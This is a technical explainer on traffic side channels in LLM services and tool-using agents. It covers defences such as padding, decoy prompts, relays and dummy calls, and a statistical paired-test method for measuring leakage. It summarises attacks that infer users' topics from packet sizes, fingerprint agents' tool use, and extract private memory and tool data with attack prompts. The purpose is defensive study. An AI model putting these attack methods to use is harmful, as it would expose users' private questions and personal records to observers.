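Random padding, like random delay, averages out, so it still leaves some information. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each of 400 pieces of an answer. The total increases by 6,200 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of only about 185. An observer can subtract 6,200 from the total to estimate the length of the answer fairly well. Padding also doesn't hide how many pieces there were or when the service sent them.

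Sending packets of one size at a constant rate would protect more, but it would add traffic and delay. McDonald and Bar Or also describe NetShaper in their review of earlier work. This program runs between applications and the network and adjusts the sizes and times of transmissions at regular intervals. It provides a differential privacy guarantee, and its operator can trade privacy against overhead. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test it against their attack.

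#### What providers have deployed

The infrastructure company Cloudflare added random-length text to its streamed AI responses in March 2024. Weiss and colleagues had shown that packet sizes revealed the length of each token, and that an attacker could often use those lengths to reconstruct the answer.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of the attack they had developed in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and others never replied. According to Microsoft's account from November 2025, OpenAI and Azure add random text in a field called `obfuscation`, and Mistral uses a field called `p`. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, but it is assessing its own product.

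Microsoft also suggests that concerned users turn off streaming or use a VPN (a service that relays their traffic through an encrypted connection). Without streaming, the whole answer arrives in one batch, so an observer can see roughly how long it is and how long it took, but not the timing of individual words. However, the user has to wait for the full answer.

#### Tool-using agents

These tests involved chatbots without tools. Padding the words in an answer barely changes a four-second pause for a database lookup or a large burst of traffic for an image. Zhang and colleagues note that major providers already used batching and padding, but the researchers' AgentPrint attack still worked well. Small changes to individual packets have little effect on the totals the attack uses.

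Zhang and colleagues suggest dummy packets, batching and traffic shaping as countermeasures. They say their supplementary materials include an initial analysis of these methods, but the paper's appendices give no results for any of them, so the study has no before-and-after figures for agents that use tools.

### Adversaries who retrain

A defence can seem effective just because the adversary in the test was trained on undefended traffic. Suppose a service adds exactly 1,000 bytes to every message. A classifier trained on the old traffic would probably fail, but once retrained it would do as well as before, because the differences in size between messages stay the same. Retraining is often easy, since an adversary can open an account with the same service, ask questions on known topics and record the padded replies.

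McDonald and Bar Or recorded new traffic for their padding test, so the score of 92.9% appears to come from a classifier trained on padded traffic. An adversary with more resources might score higher. In a separate test on 121,111 recorded conversations with no added defence, McDonald and Bar Or's classifiers all improved with more training data. AgentPrint's classifier is adapted from research on defeating defences against website fingerprinting.

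Retraining a classifier can't overcome a defence that makes traces identical. If two tools' results always leave at the same tick, in the same number of packets of the same size, no classifier can use that traffic to tell the tools apart. Randomised defences leave the traces different on average, so an adversary can learn more by collecting more recordings.

### Hiding a research agent's visits

Padding and delay don't hide which websites a research agent visits. Jeong and colleagues tested decoy prompts as a defence. A language model writes prompts on related subjects, and the agent researches them alongside the real prompt but returns only the answer to the real prompt. For example, a question about recognising depression in a friend might be paired with a decoy comparing yoga and meditation for better sleep.

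The researchers mixed the domains from the decoys with those from the real prompt and repeated their prompt-reconstruction attack, scoring it on the same four scales as before:

| Defence | Function | Domain type | Meaning | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.640 |
| One decoy | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.545 |
| Three decoys | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 0.555 |
| Five decoys | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 0.500 |
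| Five decoys, all domains shuffled | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 0.570 |

Most of the benefit came from the first decoy. Shuffling all the domains was meant to represent a stronger defence, but the attack did better against it. The test used only 20 prompts, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Jeong and colleagues report in their abstract that their defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29% with negligible loss of usefulness. They don't explain the calculation, but 29% is the average fall across their six measures with five decoys. The average is raised by a 58% fall in one measure, a language model's overall rating of similarity. The four scales in the table fell by 20–27%.

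Each decoy starts another full research task, so at about 70 domains per prompt, five decoys would add roughly 350 domains. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly measured the cost and delay.

They also don't report a test against an adversary who knows about the decoys and tries to separate them from the real prompt. Repeated questions on the same topic would help such an adversary. Suppose the agent picks five decoy topics at random from 100 each session, and Ana researches parental leave in three sessions. Parental leave appears every time, but on average only 5 × 0.05<sup>2</sup> = 0.0125 decoy topics appear in all three sessions. Reusing the same decoy topics would make the real one harder to identify.

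#### False personas

Consistent decoys can also mislead someone who builds a profile of the user. In a second defence, Jeong and colleagues had a program estimate the user's traits from keywords and choose an invented persona with conflicting traits, such as a different religion or ideology. Each real prompt then ran alongside a decoy from that persona. The table shows the median accuracy of the adversary's guesses about four kinds of trait:

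| Traits | No defence | With decoys | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational | 0.898 | 0.679 | −24.3% |
| Demographic | 0.444 | 0.408 | −8.1% |
| Psychological and political | 0.525 | 0.503 | −4.2% |
| Behavioural | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0% |

The defence protected occupational traits best and had little effect on the others. It also creates a risk, because the program's estimate of the user's religion or politics is a sensitive record. A false persona could also harm the user if an observer believed it.

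#### Visiting fewer and more general sites

An agent can avoid revealing visits by using large general sites, such as Wikipedia or Reddit, or by answering from the model's own knowledge. Jeong and colleagues recommend this but didn't test an agent restricted to such sources. Their evidence comes from a test that varied the share of visible domains and compared the attack's scores with a language model's ratings of the reports:

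| Share of domains | Report rating | Function | Domain type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.55 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| 20% | 8.60 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| 10% | 8.54 | 0.610 | 0.555 |
| 5% | 8.32 | 0.530 | 0.455 |
| 2% | 7.65 | 0.345 | 0.410 |

The researchers conclude that many visits add little to a report. If so, reducing visits is better than adding decoys. With only 5% of the domains, or three or four per prompt, the attack scored lower than with five decoys. The agent would also create less traffic, whereas five decoys multiply it by six. The choice of sites also matters, since one visit to a specialist clinic's site can reveal more than ten visits to Wikipedia.

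General sites provide less protection against observers who see full web addresses, such as a company that decrypts traffic at its gateway. A Wikipedia address, for example, contains the article's title. When the attack used full addresses instead of domains, its scores rose to 0.810 for function and 0.805 for domain type. The site's operator can also see which pages the agent reads. Relying on the model's knowledge avoids these visits, but the answer may be out of date.

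A company can enforce a list of permitted domains at its gateway. With ten equally likely domains, each visit reveals at most 3.3 bits. The gateway should check the list before the computer looks up a site's address, because an unencrypted lookup reveals the site's name even if the gateway then blocks the connection. Some tasks will fail because their sources aren't on the list, so the company should check which sites its agents need.

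### Relays that hide the destination

When an agent sends its encrypted traffic through a relay, such as a VPN or Tor, a network operator near the agent sees only the connection to the relay. Jeong and colleagues call such network-level protection the only robust safeguard for research agents, because their decoys still left the adversary with useful information.

A VPN's operator can still see the destinations, and Jeong and colleagues include VPN providers among the possible adversaries. Tor splits this information among several relays, but it is usually slower. Encrypting DNS lookups and the site name in the opening TLS message adds less overhead than either, but leaves the site's network address visible. The fewer sites share that address, the more it reveals.

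Relays also don't hide the size and timing of traffic. Zhang and colleagues point out that these patterns can reveal visited websites even through a VPN or Tor. A company that needs to hide both destination and activity would therefore have to combine a relay with padding and controlled timing. The tool provider still receives the call and can identify the company by a credential in the request, even if the relay hides the company's network address.

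### Side effects of dummy calls

Dummy calls can hide whether the agent is doing anything. Ana's company could contact the personnel-software vendor every ten seconds during an eight-hour day and send each real call in the next slot. If every request and reply had the same size, a network operator would see the same traffic whether or not anyone asked about leave. This schedule would take 2,880 calls a day, and a real call would wait five seconds on average. Contacting the vendor every ten minutes would take only 48 calls, but the average wait would be five minutes.

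At one cent per call, the ten-second schedule would cost $28.80 a day. It would also use a tenth of a 60-call-per-minute limit, so many agents doing this under one account could exceed the limit and make real calls fail. Dummy calls should only read information, and they should bypass any local cache, because a cached answer would leave a gap in the traffic that the network operator would see.

Hiding real calls from the vendor is much harder. A dummy call to an outside service is in effect a deliberate ghost call. If it uses an employee number that doesn't exist, the vendor can recognise it as fake. If it uses a colleague's number, it falsely suggests to the vendor that the colleague is considering parental leave.

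Dummy calls also make logs harder to use. An investigator may waste time on a search that no employee requested, and usage statistics may overstate how much work a team did. The company can mark dummy calls, but anyone who sees the marks can ignore the decoys, so it should keep the marks in a separate record that only investigators can read.

If the company wants to hide its activity only from the network operator, it can mark dummy calls inside the encrypted requests and ask the vendor to discard them. The vendor can still return a reply of the usual size after the usual delay. The vendor then doesn't create false records about employees or charge for the dummies, although it still sees every real call.

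## Testing a deployment for leakage

The published figures for these defences come from other organisations' agents and networks, so a company needs to test its own. The test described here uses pairs of tasks that differ only in one secret. The team runs the agent many times on both tasks in each pair and keeps only what a particular observer could record. It then checks whether a classifier or a language model can identify from those records which secret was present.

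### Noninterference

The test checks for violations of noninterference, the principle that changing the secret shouldn't change what the observer sees. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system for restricting agents' tool calls, credits the idea to Goguen and Meseguer (1982).

An agent may act differently each time it runs the same task, so the definition compares probabilities. As before, O<sub>i</sub>(S) is the part of the trace S that observer i can recover. An agent satisfies noninterference for two secrets s and s′ if

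Pr[O<sub>i</sub>(S) ∈ A | s] = Pr[O<sub>i</sub>(S) ∈ A | s′]

for every set A of possible records. This is the condition for differential privacy with ε = 0, applied to a change of secret. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) uses a looser version for timing, in which a program should be about equally likely to finish within a given number of steps whichever secret key it uses. A chat server called GabFeed failed that test.

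An agent that does useful work can't satisfy noninterference for every observer. The personnel-software vendor has to know that someone wants a parental-leave balance in order to supply it. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, adapts noninterference by specifying which information may leak. A company should do the same and test only for distinctions that an observer isn't supposed to make. For example, a network operator doesn't need to know which kind of leave Ana asked about.

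Comparing single runs can miss a leak. Suppose an agent checks the calendar in 50% of runs with one secret and 60% of runs with the other. Two runs with different secrets will differ in whether the agent checks the calendar half the time, but so will two runs with the first secret. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, use the same percentages to explain why a tester must compare frequencies over repeated runs.

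### The paired test

Suppose the company wants to know whether the network operator at Ana's office can tell questions about parental leave from questions about annual leave. The test has six steps:

1. Name the secret and the observer, and list what the observer can and can't record.
2. Write pairs of tasks that differ only in the secret.
3. Run both tasks in each pair many times, in random order, with the live system's settings.
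4. Remove everything from the recordings that the observer couldn't see.
5. Train a classifier on some of the pairs, or show them to a language model as examples, and have it guess the secret in the remaining pairs.
6. Compare the share of correct guesses with chance.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* gives a good example of the list in the first step. Its observer runs a website and can record which of the site's addresses the agent requests, how often, in what order and when. The observer doesn't know the user's question and can't see traffic to other sites, so a classifier that used that traffic would overstate what the observer can learn.

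The simplest way to keep two tasks alike is to put the secret in stored data. A tester can ask "How much leave do I have left?" in both runs, with parental leave in the test account's personnel record in one run and only annual leave in the other. Ben's agent could convert the same currencies for a file with five offers and a file with 23. If the secret has to be in the question, the team should write many versions of each question and match their lengths. The team should also invent the people in the personnel records and files, because outside providers will have records of the test calls.

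The team can use one set of full recordings for several observers by filtering it differently for each. For a network operator, the team should capture real packets on the part of the network the operator can see, because software logs omit much of the variation in size and timing.

The guessing step is a classifier two-sample test, which *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses in detail. If two sets of records come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance on records it hasn't seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab shuffle all examples before splitting them into training and test sets. With repeated tasks, the team should instead keep every run of a pair in the same set, or the classifier may succeed by recognising a task it saw in training.

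### What 124 correct guesses out of 200 mean

Suppose that the two secrets are equally likely and the classifier is right about 124 of 200 held-out runs, or 62%. Guessing would give 100 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. The result is therefore

(124 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 3.4

standard deviations above chance. If the runs are independent, pure guessing does this well less than once in 2,000 tests.

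The leak looks small when measured in bits. If the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often, each run reveals

1 + 0.62 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.62 + 0.38 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.38 ≈ 0.04 bits.

But an observer who can link several runs to the same person can guess the secret in each and take a majority vote. The table shows how often the vote is right if the secret stays the same and the errors are independent:

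| Linked runs | If each guess is right 62% of the time | If each guess is right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% |
| 11 | 80% | 63% |
| 51 | 96% | 76% |
| 101 | 99% | 84% |

A leak that barely affects someone who uses the agent once can therefore expose a long-term user. An employee who asks about the same illness every working day provides 51 runs in just over ten weeks. The risk may be lower than this suggests, because an unusual question can mislead the classifier in the same way each time. Regularly giving users new identifiers also lowers the risk by limiting how many runs an observer can link.

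The same 62% accuracy could also come from a more serious leak. *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction* (Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2024) uses lower and upper limits on how much information can leak at a given error rate. For two equally likely secrets and an error rate of 38%, those limits are about 0.04 and 0.24 bits. The leak reaches the upper limit if 24% of runs reveal the secret outright and the others reveal nothing. The classifier is then right on that 24% and on half of the remaining 76%, which gives 62%. An observer who could recognise the revealing runs would have a 94% chance of seeing at least one in a set of ten runs. The team should therefore save the classifier's confidence in each guess as well as the guess.

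### Choosing an adversary and a set of classes

A language model can interpret a collection name such as `hr-leave` without training, while a trained classifier is better suited to sizes and times. Where possible, the team should try both as adversaries, choose the stronger one using the training pairs, and test it once on the held-out pairs, because picking the best of several held-out scores would exaggerate the leak.

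Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns but needs more training data, which leaves fewer runs for the test.

A closed test with two secrets is a sensitive way to find a leak or compare two versions of a system. It doesn't show how often an observer would be right on a live network, where most sessions concern neither secret. To estimate that, the team should add ordinary tasks in realistic proportions and let the adversary answer "neither".

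When classes are unbalanced, the baseline is the accuracy of the best constant guess, such as always answering "ordinary". Accuracy can also miss a leak. For example, if a traffic pattern raises the probability of a parental-leave question from 10% to 40%, "ordinary" is still the better guess, so accuracy doesn't change even though the observer has learned something. Gupta and colleagues recommend log-loss for unbalanced classes. It is calculated from the probabilities that a classifier assigns, so it can detect this kind of leak.

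### How many runs to use

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for a test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. With two equally likely secrets and a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection requires about 105 held-out runs if the classifier's true success rate is 62%, about 620 if it is 55%, and about 3,900 if it is 52%. These counts don't include the runs used to train the classifier.

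These numbers are valid only if the runs are independent. Repeating ten pairs of tasks ten times each gives 200 runs but only ten different comparisons, so the team should write more pairs before adding repetitions.

If the suspected leak affects a single quantity, such as response time, the team can compare the two sets of measurements directly. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another then sent a prompt that began with the same text. For comparison, the researchers also sent new random prompts. They timed 250 replies of each kind in random order and tested whether the two distributions differed, using a strict significance level of 10<sup>−8</sup>. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated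 customers.

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues informed them, so the results may not describe current services. A company can still use the method to find out what a co-tenant could learn. It should repeat the test with two accounts in the same organisation, because a cache that isn't shared between organisations may still be shared within one.

### Setting a pass mark

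Checking for "no significant difference" is a poor way to decide whether a deployment passes, because a test with few runs will usually find none and one with enough runs will detect even a trivial difference. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing a threshold below which a timing leak is negligible, then testing whether the leak exceeds it. The right threshold depends on how small a difference the attacker can exploit. For example, the paper analyses a leak of about 20 processor clock cycles in encryption software, which is negligible if an attacker needs a difference of 100 nanoseconds, but not if one clock cycle is enough.

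For a classifier test, the company can set a maximum acceptable success rate and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it. Suppose the maximum is 55%. If the classifier gets 100 of 200 runs right, the upper 95% limit is 55.8%, so the system doesn't pass even though the classifier did no better than chance. With 300 of 600 right, the limit is 53.4% and the system passes.

The pass mark should depend on how many runs an observer can link. For a majority vote over 51 runs to be right no more than 60% of the time, the success rate for a single run has to stay below about 51.8%. Showing that would take roughly 5,000 held-out runs. For a long-term user, it may be easier to remove the difference than to prove it is small. For example, the vendor could return every kind of leave balance in one reply of fixed size.

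A company that tests ten secrets against five observers runs 50 tests. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the company should expect two or three alarms even if nothing leaks. Dividing 5% by 50 gives a stricter limit of 0.1% per test, and the result of 124 out of 200 would still raise an alarm under that limit.

### Measuring leakage channel by channel

A team can't tell from a single overall score which part of the system to fix. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (March 2026) compares several channels using the same measures. The researchers attacked four test systems: two agents that stored memories of earlier tasks, one system that retrieved documents and one that used a tool. For the tool-using system, they tested separately what an attacker could recover from the tool's arguments and from results repeated in the agent's output. Each test used 30 attack prompts and five random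 seeds, with models from MiniMax (two versions), Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

The table shows how often the attacker recovered at least one private item, and how often it recovered every private item that the system had used. The ranges cover the five models:

| Channel | At least one item | Every item |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, both agents | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
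| Repeated tool results | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The attack prompts explicitly asked for private material, in some cases word for word. When the researchers removed those requests from the tool prompts but kept the task, at least one item leaked in 0–3% of trials through arguments and 0–7% through repeated results. The high figures therefore measure leakage under attack rather than in normal use.

The scoring method also affected the leak count. The researchers labelled 200 outputs by hand and found leaks in 100 of them. Exact matching found only 88 of those, missing the 12 that disclosed private information in different words.

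Both tool channels in this study carry content, and the researchers didn't test logs or traces, so the results don't measure leakage through tool names, timing or call counts. A team can apply the same design to those channels by giving the adversary only the tool names, then only the times, then only the counts. It should also test them together, because several weak signals may identify a secret that none reveals alone.

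### How tests mislead

Some mistakes make a safe system appear to leak, while others hide a real leak:

| Problem | Likely result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts differ in length or style as well as in the secret | False alarm | Match them, or put the secret in stored data |
| The runs for one secret take place at a busier time of day | False alarm | Run both tasks close together, in random order |
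| Each secret has its own tool order or random seed | False alarm | Use the same settings within a pair and vary them between pairs |
| One run affects the next through a cache or rate limit | Either | Reset the system or leave a gap between runs |
| The team discards failed runs | Missed leak | Report the failure rate for each secret |
| The adversary is too weak | Missed leak | Try a stronger one, and check that it finds a known leak |

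A test's random seed can change its results. Bounite and Iklassov ran a public security benchmark for agents and changed only the seed that Python uses to order certain collections. The seed determined whether a malicious tool came first or last in the catalogue, and changing it reversed up to 17% of an agent's results. The overall attack success rate moved by at most five percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A single fixed seed makes a test repeatable but hides this sensitivity.

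Failed runs can make a system look safer than it is. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% when the model server had rejected every request. A leakage test could similarly count an agent that makes no calls as private, so the team should measure how many tasks the agent completes with and without a defence.

A failure can also disclose the secret if it happens more often with one secret than with the other. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves "termination-insensitive" noninterference for agents, a guarantee that doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a run finishes. A paired test can cover this leak if the team keeps the failed runs.

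Runs that affect one another can cause false alarms too. Dunsche and colleagues re-examined a leak that an earlier tool had reported in an encryption library. Researchers couldn't confirm the leak by reading the code. Successive measurements were strongly correlated, which is probably why the tool reported a leak.

Two controls can catch many of these problems. In one, the team gives both tasks in a pair the same secret and runs the whole test. If the classifier still beats chance, something other than the secret differs between the two groups. In the other, the team plants a known leak, such as a half-second delay for one of the secrets. If the classifier can't detect it, the test is unlikely to detect a subtler one.

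Testing only one pair of secrets can also miss a leak. *FreeSBee* (2026), which describes a way to make software run in constant time, repeated its timing measurements with several fixed inputs because some inputs reveal a leak sooner than others.

Even a well-designed test can't prove that a system is private. *Rosita++* (2021), a paper on leaks from cryptographic devices, explains that a pass means only that the test found no leak with those inputs and that number of recordings. For an agent, a pass shows only that the adversary used in the test failed on the tasks tested. An observer with a better classifier, more recordings or knowledge of the company might succeed.

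### When to repeat the test

Adding or renaming a tool can change the agent's calls as well as the catalogue, so the team should repeat the tests for every observer who can see either. If the team adds a cache or changes who shares one, it should run another timing test from a co-tenant's position. After a change to logging, the team can often apply the new filter to old runs if it saved full recordings of them.

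Changing the model requires new test runs, because the new model may choose different tools or retry more often. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, 27% of attacks recovered something from tool arguments with one MiniMax model, compared with 100% with DeepSeek. Results can also vary widely between runs of the same model. Qwen averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the five seeds.

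Running the full test for every software update would be expensive. Dunsche and colleagues suggest adding their timing test to the automatic checks that developers run on new code, with a threshold that ignores small, known leaks. A company could do the same with a few dozen task pairs and save the full test for the changes described above. It should also write new pairs occasionally, because developers who keep adjusting a defence to pass the same pairs may fix only those cases.

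The company should store the trained classifier as carefully as its detailed logs, because anyone who can record the live system's traffic could use the classifier to guess real employees' secrets.
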